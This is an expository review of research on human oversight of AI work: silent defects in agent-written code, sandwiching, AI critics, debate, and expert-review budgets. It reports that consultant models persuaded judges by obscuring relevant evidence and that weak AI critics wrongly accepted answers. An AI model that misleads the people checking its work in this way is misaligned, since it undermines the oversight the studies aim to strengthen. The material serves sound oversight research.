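In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who supervised an AI agent as it wrote short Python programs. Six called themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and 7 advanced. Each participant did six tasks. In two, the agent's program had a silent defect, meaning it broke one of the requirements but still passed the automatic checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

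Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks they failed. Average confidence was nearly as high for failures as for successes, so a team could not have found the bad programs by rechecking the ones that reviewers felt unsure about.

The participants were not idle. The table shows how far their checking got.

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
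|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without a targeted test. The largest loss came between the first two stages, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. The supplied example could not reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

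Reviewers could therefore state on the review form what mistake each test would expose. "I entered a refund to see whether the balance fell" would be an acceptable answer, but "I ran the tests and they passed" would not. Reviewers should also state what result they expected, because in five tasks participants produced the revealing evidence but didn't recognise it.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The share fixed also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants saw how their first programs had actually performed. Some of this improvement may come from practice, but it suggests that reviewers should learn whether their past verdicts were right. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1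 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The 1 of 11 figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

### Sandwiching

In these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the errors themselves. When researchers can't plant errors, they often get the right answers from experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes such a design, known as sandwiching, and credits it to Ajeya Cotra in 2021 and Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022. The model sits between non-experts, who can't do the task or check the model's work unaided, and experts, who can judge the result reliably. The non-experts use some form of scalable oversight, such as questioning the model or reading another model's criticisms. The closer their results come to what experts would have achieved, the better the method works.

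People may one day have to supervise models that no expert can fully check, and nobody could then tell whether the supervision had worked. Researchers can study this problem today by having non-experts supervise a model and experts judge whether the supervision worked.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which extra assistance gave human judges no overall advantage over talking freely with the model. In the second study, the assistance included AI-written guidelines for doing research, but experts considered many of the guidelines unhelpful.

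The design depends on the experts being right. Suppose a test has 100 questions with two options each, and the experts' answer key is wrong on 10 of them. Non-experts get 70 right without help and 90 right with it. If the key's errors are unrelated to the non-experts' errors, the non-experts will match the key on about 66 questions without help and 82 with it. The measured gain is 16 points instead of 20, a modest loss.

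Experts' mistakes in the answer key distort the results much more when non-experts make the same mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions. Working alone, the non-experts give the same wrong answers on those 10 and answer 70 of the other 90 correctly, so they match the key on 80 questions but are right on only 70. With the model's help, they answer all 10 correctly, along with 80 of the other 90. They are now right on 90 questions but still match the key on only 80, so the experiment would show no benefit from the help.

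A model that has learned a common misconception from experts' writing may teach it to the non-experts, and experts who share the misconception would then give higher scores to less accurate answers. Sandwiching is therefore safest with questions whose answers don't depend on the experts' judgment, such as planted errors or computer-checked proofs, and much less safe in fields where physicians or lawyers regularly disagree.

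Experts who can't supply the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist may not know which of four diagnoses is correct, but may be sure that it isn't the one involving the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes to evaluate and train models with such verdicts. Suppose that the experts rule out one wrong option per question, chosen at random from the three. A model that answers wrongly then has a one-in-three chance of having picked the ruled-out option, so:

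estimated accuracy = 1 − 3 × (share of questions on which the model picked the ruled-out option)

If the model picked the option the expert ruled out on 10% of the questions, its accuracy is about 70%. This estimate will be too high if experts tend to rule out the most obviously wrong option, because a model seldom picks it.

### AI critiques as an aid to experts

Specialists can use a model as a critic that lists possible errors for them to check. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. A specialist who uses AI critics should therefore also check for missing information.

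Litvak did not count false alarms, and combining several critics also adds together their false alarms. An expert has to spend time on each one and may believe some of them.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that AI help need not produce more false alarms. It tested an assistant for people who check whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who has not responded. With the assistant, which cited passages from the documents, accuracy rose by 6.0% and the time per requirement fell by over 25%. Precision, the share of positive verdicts that were right, generally rose too, and there was no evidence of a fall in recall, the share of true cases that reviewers caught. The task suits an assistant well because reviewers can open the cited passage and see whether it supports the claim.

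In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), trained scorers used an AI to help them find arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, in sleep recordings. Some accepted the AI's false alarms, and scorers using the AI usually located individual arousals no better than the AI alone. They were often more accurate than the AI on the total count, which matters more to clinicians. The paper recommends the AI especially for quality control.

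The teaching experts in the *EduPanel* study also seemed to benefit. On the scores that nobody had tampered with, their average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's view. But one researcher had set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which favours experts who moved towards the AI's view. Against reference scores that did not depend on the AI, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points. The study also had no group that scored the videos twice without seeing the AI's view, so some of the gain may have come from a second look.

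### Debate

A critic that is wrong can still be persuasive. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, so the judge hears objections to both. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes arose because the consultant had obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have had a reason to point out.

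More recent results are similar. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made human judges significantly more accurate and corrected far more beliefs than it reversed. Consultancy made the judges more confident but no more accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it with 70.1% accuracy after a debate.

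Most of these judges were not specialists in the subject, so the results apply more to the non-expert's role in sandwiching than to a cardiologist checking advice about the heart. A specialist has less to gain from hearing both sides of a familiar question, but may gain more from an objection that non-specialists could not assess. There is little direct evidence on whether debate helps specialists find errors they would otherwise miss, or how many false alarms it adds.

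Experiments with AI judges suggest one way debate could fail. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that weak models acting as critics accepted wrong answers more often than they rejected right ones. In 35% to 70% of the false acceptances on programming tasks, the critics ran only the test cases that the debaters had supplied. The participants who supervised the Python agent similarly reran the example they had been given. When the critics rejected a right answer, it was usually because they had argued their way to the wrong conclusion. A judge in a debate should therefore try at least one case that neither side has mentioned.

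### Filtering work before experts see it

Experts overseeing an AI's work may redo it themselves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people had to supervise an AI that marked students' tests. Most began by marking every test themselves, which saved no time. They later considered it more realistic to check only some, such as those with full marks, no marks or unusual answers.

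If models produce far more work than experts can read, another model can filter it first. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that rejecting a valid solution is worse than letting an invalid one through, because valid solutions are rare in research and a discarded one may be a lost discovery, while an invalid one only takes up some of an expert's time. They therefore set a low limit on false rejections, such as 5% of valid solutions, and reject as many invalid solutions as that limit allows.

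Their filter works in two steps. One model looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in progressively smaller parts of it. A second model checks whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The idea is that judging a particular objection is easier than finding one.

Nie and colleagues tested the filter on solutions to First Proof problems. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025, because it was fairly weak. With false rejections held to 5%, the filter removed 58.0% of the invalid solutions. Asking the same model for 16 verdicts on each whole solution and counting votes removed only 35.9%. Both figures are somewhat high because the researchers set the cutoff using the same solutions on which they measured performance.

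With stronger models, the filter found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it checked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main results still held after corrections. A filter that rejected every paper with a real error would have rejected all 11, so the second model is needed to judge how serious each error is.

AI grading remains imprecise even with careful instructions. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a procedure that cut an AI grader's false acceptances of written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5. On solutions in computer code, the procedure raised agreement with human evaluators from 54.2% to 63.3%, but more than a third of the verdicts still differed.

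### When models disagree

Experts also have to decide which items need more than one reader. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that disagreement between models can help identify these items. Thirteen models classified political texts, for instance by whether they concerned fiscal policy. For two topics, the researchers then asked five political scientists with relevant expertise to classify the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least.

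The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that the models labeled the same way, but 60% of the time on texts that the models labeled differently. The second figure is not far above the 50% agreement that random labeling would produce with two possible labels. The sample is small, but the three researchers saw the same pattern in their own labels across 14 topics.

Some of these disagreements came from vague instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one topic, agreement among the three of them rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. They had already classified the same texts, so practice may have contributed. Reading a few disputed items together and then fixing the instructions is still probably a better use of an hour than voting on many of them one by one.

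Some disagreements remain even when the rules are clear. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the evaluation company Forum AI, recommends passing these to a larger group of experts and taking a majority vote if that group can't agree.

Agreement between models is less informative than disagreement. Even on texts where the models agreed, the experts' label differed from a model's about one time in ten. Models can share a mistake, so experts should also read a few items where every model agrees.

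### A hundred hours of expert time

Suppose a mathematics group has 300 AI-written proofs, of which 30 are valid, and 100 hours of specialists' time. Each proof takes half an hour to read, so the specialists can read 200. If they picked proofs at random and never made a mistake, they would find 20 valid ones on average, or one for every ten they read.

Nie and colleagues give a formula for the cost when a filter goes first. Let p be the share of proofs that are valid, r the share of invalid proofs that the filter rejects, and f the share of valid proofs that it rejects. Then:

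readings per valid proof = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

With p = 0.1, r = 0.58 and f = 0.05, this comes to 1 + 0.378 / 0.095, or about 5. The filter passes 142 proofs, of which 28 or 29 are valid, and the specialists can read all of them in 71 hours. The remaining 29 hours can go towards catching the specialists' own mistakes:

| Use | Readings | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on proofs with planted errors, with feedback | 8 | 4 |
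| First reading of every proof that passes the filter | 142 | 71 |
| Second reading where models' verdicts are most divided | 36 | 18 |
| Third reading where the first two specialists disagree | 14 | 7 |
| **Total** | **200** | **100** |

If specialists disagree on 40% of the proofs that models disagree on, as the political scientists did with political texts, 36 second readings of such proofs will yield about 14 disputes. On proofs where the models agree, 36 second readings would yield only two or three. The rates for proofs may differ from those for political texts, so the group should revise these estimates after the first dozen second readings. It should also start with proofs that the first specialist accepted, because a wrongly accepted proof could be published.

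The second reader should not see the first reader's verdict. The third reader should see both verdicts and the exact step they disagree on, and may then need much less than half an hour.

Under this plan, specialists don't read the 158 proofs that the filter rejected. If the filter works as intended, only one or two of those are valid, and reading a handful would probably miss them. A better check is to run the filter on proofs already known to be valid, which takes only computing time. If it accepts 60 out of 60, its rate of false rejections is probably below 5%, because a filter with a 5% rate would do this only about one time in twenty. The 60 proofs need to resemble the new proofs in length and style, or the result may not apply to them.

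A filter helps less as models improve. If half of the 300 proofs were valid, the group would need two readings per valid proof when choosing proofs at random. The filter would reduce this only to 1.4 and would still discard one valid proof in twenty. The group might then do better to skip the filter and give more of the proofs a second reader.
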